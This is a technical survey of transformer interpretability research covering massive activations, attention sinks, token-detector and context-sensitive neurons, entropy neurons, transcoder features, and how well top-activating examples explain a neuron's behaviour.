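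If models create massive activations because attention needs a constant, providing one directly should make them unnecessary. Sun, Chen and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model in which every head had an extra learned key and value vector that did not depend on the text. It performed as well as a standard GPT-2 and had no massive activations. Adding a special sink token at the start of the text did not remove them. These results are causal evidence about training, but from a small model. Owen and colleagues tested the extra keys and values in a LLaMA model with about 1 billion parameters and concluded that the method does not work for every model.

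Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the nearly constant vectors of spike tokens as implicit parameters, because the model can use them like learned weights. A spike token's key lies in only one or two dimensions and barely changes between texts. A head can learn to place its queries close to this key, which creates an attention sink.

Their training experiments show that massive activations are neither necessary nor sufficient for attention sinks. The table gives the share of attention heads with a sink. A head has a sink if one position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30 percent of its attention on average.

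| Training set-up | Largest activation | Heads with a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 3,818 | 46.0% |
| Additional RMSNorm on block outputs | 520 | 44.7% |
| DynamicTanh in place of RMSNorm | 153 | 61.0% |
| Attention gates that depend on the hidden state | 186 | 6.4% |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 38,470 | 13.0% |

The models with the additional RMSNorm or DynamicTanh have sinks without values in the thousands. The model in the last row learned only from predictions with a long context. Its largest activation was ten times that of the standard model, but far fewer of its heads had a sink. Because each of these changes affects the whole training run, they show that a model can learn one phenomenon without the other, but not that a finished model would still work without its massive activations. When Owen and colleagues set these activations to zero in LLaMA-3.2-1B, its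 perplexity rose from 9.07 to 6,249.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) defines an attention sink partly by its low information content. A token that receives much attention because it is informative would not count as a sink. So the claim that sinks are uninformative is partly true by definition, and the interventions on massive activations are better evidence.

### Limits on token mixing

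Attention sinks may be useful because they limit how much tokens mix. If a head places 90 percent of its attention on a token with a value vector near zero, the other tokens share the remaining 10 percent, so a change in one of them has little effect on the head's output.

*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) tested this in Gemma 7B by changing a token and measuring how much other representations changed. The change spread much further when the text lacked the beginning-of-text marker that normally serves as the sink. However, this intervention removes the marker, not just the massive activations, and gives the model a kind of input that may have been rare in training.

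*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (ICML 2026) argues that attention sinks reduce mixing among ordinary tokens, while massive activations reduce mixing between the sink and the other tokens. The near-constant vectors may explain how this works, because a spike token that always supplies the same value vector can't pass on its own content.

The paper supports its theory with an experiment in which massive activations were absent. Removing the sink token's value vector was enough to bring the attention sinks back. This fits the idea that massive activations keep a sink from adding unwanted content, since a sink without a value vector has no content to add.

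### Distance from the boundaries of neurons

Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, propose a function that doesn't involve attention. A ReLU neuron switches on or off where its pre-activation is zero. The distance between an input x and this boundary is

|w·x + b| / |w|

If channel k contains a massive activation and the neuron has a substantial weight for that channel, the product w_k·x_k dominates the numerator. The input then lies far from the boundary, and a small change doesn't switch the neuron. Fahradyan and colleagues prove that every boundary in a layer is more than δ away if

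|x_k| > (δ·|w| + |b|) / (|w_k| − η·|w_rest|)

holds for every neuron. Here w_rest contains the neuron's weights for all other channels, and η is a number below 1 such that the rest of x is shorter than η·|x_k|. With |w| = 1, w_k = 0.1, η = 0.05 and b = 0, for example, a value of 20 guarantees a distance of 1.

The proof requires the denominator to be positive for every neuron, so every neuron must have a large enough weight for the same channel. In a transformer, RMSNorm also caps the benefit because it limits each normalised value, so the distance stops growing once the massive activation dominates the vector.

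Fahradyan and colleagues compared zeroing the largest activations with zeroing random ones. They measured consistency, the share of predictions that stay the same when an attacker makes small changes designed to alter them, and counted the neuron boundaries that pass close to an input.

| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Nearby boundaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | none | 63.5% | 59.4% | 11.7 |
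| Small GPT | 4 largest | 26.0% | 2.0% | 43.1 |
| Small GPT | 4 random | 63.7% | 57.3% | 11.6 |
| Pythia-160M | none | 41.2% | 6.6% | 2,483 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 largest | 21.1% | 1.0% | 3,256 |
| Pythia-160M | 6 random | 40.6% | 6.1% | 2,518 |

Removing the largest values causes more boundaries to lie nearby. Whether this explains the loss of consistency is less clear, because the same intervention badly damages ordinary accuracy. The control removes random activations, which are mostly small, so it does not match the size of the change. During training, massive activations, greater distance from boundaries and resistance to attacks appear at about the same time, but this evidence is correlational.

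The paper also reports unusually large activations in networks without attention, including one that recognises handwritten digits. If these are the same phenomenon, supporting attention sinks can't be the only reason massive activations develop.

### Sinks that depend on the text

The evidence for constant values is strongest at the first token. Later sinks may differ, because their number and position depend on the text. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather information from preceding tokens, so they can't always serve as neutral places to put unneeded attention.

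This seems to conflict with the finding that delimiters attend mostly to themselves. Both findings can be true if delimiters gather context in only some heads or layers. The context would then occupy the delimiters' ordinary channels, which a constant massive activation doesn't overwrite.

Zhang, Khan and Papyan (2025) argue in *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* that later sinks mark the tokens that attend to them. On one text, an attention head in layer 3 of Phi-3 Medium had two sinks. When they reduced the head's output to its main directions of variation, the tokens fell into groups according to the sink they attended to. Similar groups were still visible in layer 17.

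They also construct a small two-layer attention model to show why such marks could be useful. The model receives a list of numbers with a separator somewhere in the middle and has to average the numbers after it. Each number x has the vector (x, −1), and the separator has the vector (0, −s), where s is very large. Attention scores in the first layer are dot products of these vectors, so each number after the separator has a score of s with it and places nearly all its attention there. Numbers before the separator can't attend to it. The head copies a large value into the second coordinate of each number after the separator, and the second layer averages only the numbers with that mark.

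In this model, a large value contains information about a token's position relative to the separator, not about the number itself. The theorem shows that the mechanism can solve the task, but not that a trained language model uses it.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such a use by compressing Phi-3 Medium to half its size with each of three methods. The compressed model that kept its sinks benefited more from additional examples in the prompt than the two that lost some of their sinks. Since the methods also differ in other ways, this is weak evidence that the marks help. They accept that the first token's sink may act as a bias and limit their account to later sinks.

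### Information in less extreme outliers

Outliers smaller than massive activations can carry information about a text. One test used three GPT-2 models, three small Pythia models, and sentences on ten subjects with twelve attributes, such as tone or language. For each combination of subject and attribute, a classifier estimated how residual-stream values are distributed in every layer. It then assigned new sentences to the combination that made their values most likely.

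In four of the six models, the classifier did better when it used only values far out in the tails. Its average F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, rose by 0.03 for the subject and 0.06 for the attribute. The tail-only classifier failed almost completely with Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, for unknown reasons.

Japanese was the easiest attribute to recognise, followed by Spanish and capital letters. For many subjects the score was only between 0.2 and 0.35. The classifier classified whole sentences, without using the channel each value came from. The result shows that the sizes of outliers depend on the text, but not that the size of any one outlier identifies its token.

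Outlier dimensions seem to be related to word frequency. Puccetti and colleagues (2022), as cited by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, link outlier dimensions in BERT-sized models to how often tokens occur in the training data. Macocco and colleagues connect the outlier dimensions in the last layer with a tendency to predict frequent words, which concerns the next token more than the current one.

An outlier dimension in this sense is extreme on at least half of all inputs, so observing that it is extreme gives at most one bit of information, though its exact value could give more.

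### Vision and diffusion transformers

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. All patches can attend to one another, so none is isolated like the first word of a text. Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in large versions of CLIP and DINOv2, two families of image models. The activations occurred in fixed channels with nearly constant values across 1,000 images, but in different patches from image to image. In CLIP, setting the two largest values to zero greatly reduced accuracy, while setting them to their means hardly changed it.

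In 2023, Darcet and colleagues instead found that patches with unusually long vectors hold less information about their own part of the image and more about the image as a whole. They proposed adding register tokens, learned tokens that belong to no patch, to give the model another place for global information.

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested this interpretation in DINOv2 models with four registers. In the largest model, massive activations appeared in only one of the registers and in none of the patches. They replaced all register vectors in every layer with averages over 10,000 images, which removes anything specific to the current image. Classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points across four model sizes. They concluded that registers act as biases and do not collect global information.

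This shows that the models don't need image-specific information in their registers for classification. Long patch vectors in models without registers could still contain global information, even if the classifier doesn't depend on it. That information could be in the many channels without massive activations.

*Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* (2026) calls massive activations the main carriers of semantic information in diffusion transformers, which generate images by removing noise in steps. However, it uses the term for a few channels that account for most of the total activation across an image's tokens. These channels are more like the outlier dimensions of language models than like isolated values at one token.

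*Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared 1,000 text prompts and found that the size of these activations depends mainly on the current denoising step, and that the prompt has almost no effect. The two papers may be compatible, because the denoising step could set the overall size of the activations while their pattern across the image carries the image's content.

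## When a feed-forward neuron fires strongly, is it responding to a token or to a sum over context?

A massive activation reveals little about its token, but most neurons in a feed-forward block don't contribute to massive activations. Some of these neurons fire strongly only at one word. Others fire when many of the surrounding words share a dialect or a subject, even if the current token is "the". Some respond to several unrelated features, and some change the model's confidence when they fire strongly, rather than favouring any word.

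### Neurons that detect a single token

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (*Neurons in Large Language Models*, 2024) studied OPT, a family of models from 2022 with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero. They recorded which neurons were active on more than 5 million tokens of text and looked for token detectors, which are neurons that fire if and only if the current token belongs to a small group.

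Voita and colleagues first selected neurons for which one to five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of all activations. Of those tokens, they kept the ones that activated the neuron at least 95 percent of the time. If the remaining tokens still accounted for 95 percent of the neuron's activations, they counted the neuron as a token detector. A detector's tokens are usually variants of one word that differ in capitalisation, ending or a preceding space.

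The largest model has 5,351 token detectors, about 0.2 percent of its roughly 2.4 million neurons, and smaller models have fewer. In the smaller models, the number of detectors per layer rises and then falls, while models with 13 billion parameters or more already have many in the first layer. No layer of the largest model covers more than about 1,500 tokens, but each covers mostly new ones, so together the layers cover over 10,000. Results for sequences of two and three tokens followed the same pattern, with an even larger gap between small and large models. Neurons that never fire, which Voita and colleagues call dead, are concentrated in the first half of the network. In some of the largest model's early layers, more than 70 percent of the neurons stayed at zero across over 20 million tokens.

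A token detector is a real example of the neuron in the first section that responds to only one word.

Voita and colleagues compared each token detector's output vector with the vectors that the model uses to score possible next tokens. For over 80 percent of the detectors, the output pointed away from the vectors of the tokens that activate them. Such a neuron's activation is good evidence about the current token, but its output reduces that token's trace in the residual stream and promotes likely continuations.

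These criteria treat all non-zero activations alike, so a neuron could pass even if some of its highest activations were among the 5 percent that occur on other tokens. Voita and colleagues also excluded the beginning-of-text marker, because it causes most of the activations of many neurons. The result also depends on the architecture. The 350-million-parameter OPT model, which normalises after each block instead of before it, has no dead neurons and no comparable specialisation.

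Some neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the token or the topic. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons fire in repeating ranges of positions, and together these ranges cover the whole context window. A high value in one of these neurons shows that the token is in one of that neuron's ranges.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

If a neuron has a clear job, other training runs may produce a neuron with the same job. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested this with five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random seed. They ran all five on 100 million tokens and correlated every neuron in one model with every neuron in the others. For neuron i they computed

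excess correlation = average over the other models of (max_j r_ij − max_j r̃_ij)

Here r_ij is the correlation with neuron j of another model, and r̃_ij is the correlation with a random mixture of that model's neurons. The subtraction removes the similarity that arbitrary directions would show.

Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons, about 1.3 percent, had an excess correlation above 0.5. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues call these neurons universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M and about 4 percent in GPT-2 small.

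Besides kurtosis, the study measured skew, the average of (z − mean)³ divided by the cube of the standard deviation. Skew is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis compared with other neurons in the same layer, which typically had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian. Universal neurons also had large negative biases, so their pre-activation is usually negative and occasionally very positive.

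A rare feature can produce this shape. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation is standard normal on most tokens, but the feature raises it by 10 on one token in 1,000. The overall distribution then has a skew of 0.86 and a kurtosis of 11.2, and nearly every value above 5 comes from the feature. For a Gaussian neuron, the highest of 100 million values is only about 5.6 standard deviations above the mean and comes from the same distribution as the rest.

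High skew and kurtosis do not show that a neuron detects its current token, only that something rare drives it. To find out what, Gurnee and colleagues labelled tokens with several hundred properties, such as "contains a digit", and measured how much of a neuron's variance each label explains:

1 − ((1 − β) · σ²(v | label absent) + β · σ²(v | label present)) / σ²(v)

where v is the activation and β is the fraction of tokens with the label.

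The most common universal neurons respond to a particular word or word fragment, and most of these are in the first two layers. A related group fires on individual letters and, more weakly, on tokens that begin with the same letter. The models have such neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Other universal neurons respond to grammatical properties, topics or position in the text.

Some neurons, mostly in layers 4 to 6, respond to the previous token, so a reader could misinterpret their high activations. One fires when the previous token contains a comma. This cause is simple and specific, but a list of the tokens where the neuron fires would show whatever words happen to follow commas.

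### Transcoder features that match single neurons

OPT and GPT-2 are old models, and most new ones use gated units instead of ReLU or GELU. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) provides more recent evidence by comparing neurons with transcoder features in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models.

A transcoder, the trained substitute for a feed-forward block mentioned in the first section, receives the same input h as the block and learns to reproduce its output. It usually has many more units than the block has neurons, but only a few of them are active at a time:

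f = S(W_enc · h + b), and then output ≈ W_dec · f + c

S sets most units to zero, for example by keeping only the 64 largest. Each unit, or feature, has an encoder direction that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the output.

To compare a feature with a gated neuron, one needs a single input direction for the neuron, which has two weight vectors. When the gate sum g is large and positive, SiLU barely changes it, so the activation is about

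g · u = ((u + g)² − (u − g)²) / 4

where u is the up sum. A large positive value therefore requires a large u + g, and a large negative value requires u − g to be large in size. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign of the activation, with the sum and the difference of the up and gate weights as their input directions.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder and decoder both closely match the input and output directions of the same neuron, with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features make up 6 to 37 percent of the transcoder's features but 58 to 83 percent of its activations. In early layers, neuron features are often rare.

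Features and neurons with matching weights also behave alike. For each neuron feature, Shabalin and Piotrowski used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature fires at a token. The median AUC was at least 0.977. At an AUC of 0.977, if one picks a random token where the feature fires and another where it doesn't, the neuron's activation is higher at the first 97.7 percent of the time. This figure covers only features already matched to a neuron by their weights, so it doesn't measure what share of all features correspond to neurons. The matched pairs also differ in how often they fire. In the layer the researchers examined, a typical neuron feature fires only about a third as often as its neuron.

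Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained transcoders twice with different random seeds. In most settings, over half of the features that appeared in both runs were neuron features. This suggests that many late-layer neurons are meaningful units, not arbitrary mixtures, since transcoders trained separately learn the same ones.

A unit can be meaningful without representing a token. In Gemma 3 4B, seven of eight features that peak at particular character positions within a line follow the response of a single neuron. In Llama-3.1-8B, neuron features matching a group of 28 neurons known from earlier work help the model add numbers, and removing their contributions lowered its accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. The current token alone doesn't provide the relevant information, which is the length of the current line in the first case and the values of two numbers in the second.

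### Neurons that sum over the surrounding text

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, shows in detail how a neuron can collect small contributions from a long stretch of text. The analysis covers the first layer of GPT-2 small, where each token's vector going into attention is still just the sum of one vector for the token's identity and one for its position.

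Attention first computes a score for each earlier token and then takes the exponential. If the score is approximately one term for position plus one for content, the exponential turns the sum into a product. The weight that a head gives to token i is then

a_i = pos_i · content(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j · content(x_j)

Here x_i is the token at position i, and pos_i is the weight position i would receive if all tokens were identical. LayerNorm prevents an exact split between position and content, but the approximation typically moves only about 5 percent of the attention to different positions.

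The denominator depends on every token in the text, so the contribution of one word depends on all the others. In some heads, however, it hardly varies. Suppose a head spreads its attention over many positions and its scores depend only weakly on content. The denominator is then an average of many similar numbers. If one models the tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, with the current token fixed, its variance is about

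(Σ_j pos_j²) · variance of content(x)

When attention is spread evenly over 500 tokens, the squares of the positional weights sum to 0.002, so the denominator's standard deviation is 4.5 percent of a single content value's. The reciprocal of this sum, 500, is the effective number N from the first section, computed with the positional weights as the shares.

Gibson measured the denominators of six such heads on one calibration text and treated them as constants. Once the denominators are fixed, every word contributes independently of the others. The combined contribution of the six heads to a neuron's pre-activation becomes

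Σ_i pos_i · C(x_i)

where C(x_i) is the contribution that token x_i would make if it received all the weight. One can calculate C from the model's weights for every item in the vocabulary. The neuron then works somewhat like a spam filter that gives each word a score, except that attention averages the scores instead of adding them up.

Gibson fixed the current token as "the" in the middle of the text window and looked for neurons to which many words contribute strongly. A neuron qualified if its 20th-largest value of C, ignoring sign, exceeded a threshold, which Gibson set so that at least 100 neurons would pass. Gibson reports that the method can find hundreds of context-sensitive neurons among the 3,072 in the layer. One responds to Commonwealth English. Words such as "favour", "centre", "whilst" and "London" raise its pre-activation, while "color", "defense" and "Texas" lower it. It wasn't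 active on the calibration text, so Gibson found it from the weights. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

To check the approximation, Gibson ran the model on 1,000 random web texts, replaced the current token with "the" at each position, and measured what the six heads actually contributed. The median correlation between the approximate and actual contributions was 0.95, and a median of 14 percent of the variance was left unexplained. The approximation was less accurate on texts with an unusual proportion of common function words. For a neuron that responds to religious texts, it consistently underestimated the contribution from the Bible.

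These figures are better evidence for the arithmetic than for the neurons' meanings. The language model DeepSeek-R1 assigned most of the labels from each neuron's list of top words, and was told to leave out neurons that looked meaningless or offensive. The correlation also covers only the six heads. A neuron's full pre-activation includes the other heads, its bias and the current token's own vector, which could prevent the neuron from firing at words other than "the".

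Even so, this is the clearest example of a diffuse sum over tokens. Suppose 100 of 500 equally weighted tokens have C = 5 and the rest have C = 0. The heads then contribute 1 to the pre-activation. Each of the 100 tokens supplies 1 percent of that contribution, so N is 100 and removing any one token barely changes the result. A single token with C = 5 among 500 would contribute only 0.01, so a strong response requires many such tokens.

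The tokens' contributions agree because they have a common cause. A British author writes both "favour" and "centre", so the contributions rise together, as they did with the shared factor F in the earlier calculation. The neuron's value therefore has a clear meaning even though no single token explains it. A high value at "the" is information about the text rather than about the word "the".

Context neurons also exist in later layers. In their sparse-probing study, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers on average neuron activations to find neurons that identify the language or type of a text. One neuron in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model fires at the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use the same keyword. The token is the same, so the difference has to come from context.

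The study also set such neurons to zero. Removing one neuron that responds to French raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Other types of text were nearly unaffected. This shows that the models use these neurons, but not how many words contribute to each high value. A French neuron may respond partly to the current word, and it does fire at French names in texts in other languages.

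### Several weak features in one neuron

A high value can also be a sum over features that have no common cause. Gurnee and colleagues searched the early layers of the Pythia models for neurons that respond to a compound term such as "social security" but not to either word in other combinations. They tested 21 terms and found many neurons that separated these cases almost perfectly. But on a broader collection of text, the same neurons also fired on many different, unrelated phrases.

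Three neurons in one layer were each usually more active at "social security" than when only one of the words was present, but other phrases could produce even higher values. The sum of the three activations distinguished the compound almost perfectly. A phrase that activates one of the neurons usually doesn't activate the other two, so the model can recognise the compound from their combination, whereas many phrases could explain a high value in only one of them.

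More recent models have the same problem. For each of 1,500 common two-word phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the neuron that best distinguished it. The average AUC was 0.988, yet almost none of these neurons had the phrase as their most strongly activating example. For transcoder features, the most strongly activating example was the right phrase 75.6 percent of the time. A neuron can therefore have consistently high activations on a phrase even though a high activation is not reliable evidence that the phrase is present.

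A small example shows how weakly present features can add up in a polysemantic neuron. Suppose a ReLU neuron responds equally to two unrelated features, A and B, with strengths a and b:

n = max(0, 4a + 4b − 3)

| Strength of A | Strength of B | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

At half strength, neither feature activates the neuron alone, but together they activate it as strongly as one feature at full strength. At 0.6 each, they activate it more strongly than either can alone at full strength. The text that activates the neuron most would then be one where neither feature is fully present.

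A gated unit can increase the effect. If its gate and up sums both equal 4a + 4b, one feature at half strength gives an activation of 3.5 and both at half strength give 15.7, so doubling the input more than quadruples the output.

This happens more often when the neuron has more features. If two independent features are each at half strength on 1 percent of tokens, they coincide on 0.01 percent. With 50 such features, at least two coincide on about 9 percent of tokens. The negative constant in the example removes single weak features but not these coincidences. The sparse-probing study found the largest combinations of input weights and negative biases in early layers, as one would expect if the model uses biases to suppress weak interference there.

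The compound-word results show that one neuron has many features, and that several neurons together can identify one of them. They do not show how often several weak features combine to produce a high value in one neuron. A case study by Shabalin and Piotrowski suggests that high values may often have more distinct causes. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active. For a neuron that is part of a transcoder feature for "red", the activations that coincide with the feature form a group clearly separate from the neuron's unrelated uses. The separation would probably be less clear if the neuron were mostly adding up weak, unrelated features. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat this single example as preliminary.

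### High values that change confidence

Even when the cause of a high value is clear, its effect may not involve any particular word. The entropy neurons mentioned in the first section write large vectors to the residual stream in the last layer but barely change the relative scores of possible next tokens. (Entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are.)

*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* explains how entropy neurons work. The model multiplies its final vector by an unembedding matrix to give each vocabulary item a score. In GPT-2 small, this matrix maps about a dozen of the 768 directions to almost zero. Entropy neurons write mainly to these directions, so their output has little direct effect on the scores. But before the multiplication, the final LayerNorm divides the whole vector by its standard deviation. A large component in one of these directions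 increases this divisor and shrinks the vector's other components.

For example, suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 30, and an entropy neuron adds a perpendicular component of length 40. The total length becomes 50, so after normalisation the scores are 60 percent as large as before. If the two leading tokens had scores 5 apart, the gap shrinks to 3. The order of the tokens stays the same, but with only those two candidates, the probability of the leading token falls from 99.3 to 95.3 percent.

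The study tested this by replacing a neuron's activation with its mean and measuring the change in loss, once with the LayerNorm divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. Fixing the divisor made no significant difference for randomly selected neurons, but it made the effect much smaller for the six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. The study also found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which use RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm.

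A neuron can fire strongly in response to a pattern in the text. When a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice in a row, GPT-2 small became very confident during the repetition, and the activation of several entropy neurons changed. One of them, neuron 2378 in the last layer, reduced this confidence. When researchers kept its activation from rising above its average during the first occurrence, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent. A high value in this neuron is evidence of repetition, a property of the whole passage.

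Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues identified other neurons that influence attention by making a head in a later layer attend more to the beginning-of-text marker. In the median head of one GPT-2 medium model, the marker's output vector is 19 times shorter than that of other tokens, so attending to it largely switches the head off. Listing the words that such a neuron promotes would not reveal this function.

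### How to test an individual neuron

One can find out what produced a particular high value by dividing the pre-activation in two ways at once, by source token s and by earlier component m:

z = b + Σ_s Σ_m c_sm

The input to a first-layer neuron can be split into contributions from the attention heads and the current token's own vector. This split is exact if the attention weights and normalisation divisors are held fixed. Later layers also require a rule for dividing the outputs of earlier feed-forward blocks among the source tokens, because those blocks are nonlinear. *DePass* provides such a rule.

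It makes sense to subtract each component's average contribution first, because a head that contributes 3 at every token supplies a large part of every high value but doesn't explain why any of them is high. The remaining contributions show how much comes from the current token. They also show how concentrated the rest is, as measured by N and the shares of the actual sum.

The second step is to remove the largest contributors and run the model again, this time letting attention and normalisation change. A control should remove random contributors, preferably of similar total size. The different kinds of neurons should then react differently:

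| Neuron | Current token replaced | Strongest context token removed | 100 strongest context tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token detector | falls sharply | little change | little change |
| Previous-token neuron | little change | falls sharply | falls sharply |
| Context neuron with a diffuse sum | depends on the new token | little change | falls sharply |

For a polysemantic neuron, one would also have to divide the input by feature, because a single token can carry several weak features. Removal can also mislead, because if the model has two routes for the same information, removing one may change little even though it contributed to the original value. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues point out this problem for previous-token neurons, since attention heads can also supply information about the previous token.

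Several studies have done parts of this test. Gibson split the contribution of six attention heads by source token for many neurons, but these neurons were all in one layer and were selected for their sensitivity to context. Oskin selected neurons by their role in a prediction, split their input by component, and removed the largest contributors.

In the repetition experiment, *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* effectively switched off three upstream induction heads by forcing them to attend only to the first token. Disabling one head substantially lowered the activation of neuron 2378. Disabling either of the others alone had little effect, but disabling all three brought the activation close to its level before the repetition. In this case, a few heads account for most of the increase, although they detect a pattern that extends over many tokens.

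None of these studies applies the full test to a large random sample of neurons, so they do not show what proportion of strong responses comes from one token, a broad context or a mixture of features.

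## How much of a neuron's behaviour do its highest activations account for?

Tracing the inputs behind even one activation takes a lot of work, so researchers usually interpret a neuron from the ten or twenty texts or images that activate it most. If these are all recipes, they label the neuron "recipes".

The method assumes that a neuron's weaker activations are fainter responses to the same thing as its highest activations, and that the highest activations account for most of its effect on the output. Either assumption can be false while the other is true. The "again" neuron in OLMo-7B-0424 showed its clearest pattern at activations below 1.58, while its highest activations had no obvious pattern. Another neuron might respond to recipes at every activation level but affect the output mainly through thousands of weak activations.

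### The share of the effect at the top of the range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested the second assumption on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that classifies images. Its neurons are channels that apply the same weights at every location in an image, and Oikarinen and Weng used the average over all locations as the activation. They set one channel at a time to zero and compared the network's answers on the ImageNet validation set with and without it. A channel's impact on an image is

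impact = (ΔAcc − ΔLoss) / 2

For each image, ΔAcc starts as 1 if only the intact network classifies the image correctly, −1 if only the altered network does, and 0 otherwise. This score is then divided by the number of images the intact network gets right. ΔLoss is the intact network's loss on the image minus the altered network's loss, divided by the intact network's total loss. A positive impact means the channel helps.

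They then ranked the images by activation and calculated what share of the channel's total effect, ignoring signs, came from the top-ranked images. The first three columns of percentages below are their averages. The last two are calculations for hypothetical neurons whose effect is proportional to their activation.

| Images with the highest activations | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers | Rectified Gaussian | Rare feature |
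|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% | 0.28% | 33% |
| 0.2% (100 images) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 1.6% | over 99% |
| 2% (1,000 images) | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% | 12% | 100% |
| 10% (5,000 images) | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 44% | 100% |
| 50% (25,000 images) | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% | 100% | 100% |

MILAN, which automatically describes a neuron from the 15 images that activate it most, therefore uses images that account for about 0.25 percent of the impact. The top images account for somewhat more in the last layers, where channels respond to more complex things, but even there the top 10 percent account for less than half.

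A low share is partly unavoidable because 15 images are a very small sample of the validation set, which contains 50 images of each of 1,000 classes. If a channel affected all 50 images of one class equally and no others, the top 15 would account for 30 percent of its impact. The top 100 would account for all of it, but the measured average for the top 100 is 1.5 percent. The typical channel is therefore very different from a detector for a single class.

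Summing absolute impacts also gives a lot of weight to the many images with small effects. If 100 images each had an impact of 100 and the other 49,900 each had an impact of 1, the top 100 would account for only 17 percent of the total, even though the others were barely affected. Setting a channel to zero also removes any constant amount it contributes across all images, and this counts as impact even though it doesn't depend on the image.

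The two calculated columns show that the answer depends strongly on the distribution of activations. The rectified Gaussian column describes a neuron that applies ReLU to a standard normal pre-activation. The share of its total activation that comes from inputs with activations above a threshold t is e^(−t²/2), which gives 0.28 percent for the top 0.03 percent of inputs. This is close to the average in ResNet-50. The agreement may be partly accidental, since impact isn't proportional to activation, but the calculation shows that small shares are normal for a neuron that is active on half of all inputs.

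The last column uses the earlier example of a neuron with a rare feature that adds 10 to a standard normal pre-activation on one input in 1,000. With a bias of −3 and ReLU, the neuron outputs zero on nearly all other inputs, and the top 0.2 percent of inputs account for almost all of its activation. In GPT-2 medium, the universal neurons resemble this example, and most of the others are closer to the Gaussian one. We can't tell from an image network's results how common each type is in a language model. To measure that, one would have to rank tokens by activation and add up the changes in next-token loss.

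### Different concepts at different levels

In some ResNet-50 channels, too, the highest activations are not typical of the rest of the range. Neuron 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but at lower levels it responds to dogs and similar animals. A description based on its top images mentions only snow. By contrast, neuron 140 responds to birds throughout its range, although the types of birds change.

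Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as w₁ · dog + w₂ · pet, and fit the weights to all of its activations. To predict the neuron's activation on an image, they use a separate model to estimate how likely each concept is to be present, then apply the weights to these estimates. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the true activations, compared with 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, which uses the top 100 images, and 0.09 for MILAN.

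Descriptions that covered more of the activation range still left most of the neurons' effect unexplained. Oikarinen and Weng replaced the true activations with the predicted ones and measured how much the loss on each image changed. Compared with using the neuron's mean activation for every image, the weighted sums reduced this error by 7 percent, and MILAN's descriptions reduced it by 1.4 percent. So explaining only the top examples is one reason for poor descriptions, but not the main one. The neurons may have no short description, or the model that estimates the concepts may be too inaccurate.

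La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, examined the range in more detail. They sorted each unit's non-zero activations into five groups by size and searched for the best description of each group. A description combines up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT. Its score is

(area where the unit is in the group's range and the description is true) / (area where at least one of these holds)

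The areas come from images in which people outlined and labelled objects, colours and scenes. Most of the experiments used the last layer of ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet-50.

Some units respond to one theme more specifically as their activation rises. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific surroundings. Unit 368 instead responds to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different activation levels. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 randomly chosen units by hand and judged about 85 percent of them polysemantic over the whole activation range. Mu and Andreas had earlier found 31 percent using only the highest activations.

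The two percentages are not directly comparable, because examining five groups gives a unit more chances to show an unrelated concept. If each group independently had a 31 percent chance of showing one, 84 percent of units would show one in at least one group. The increase therefore doesn't prove that low activations are more mixed than high ones. La Rosa and colleagues also warn that these judgements are subjective.

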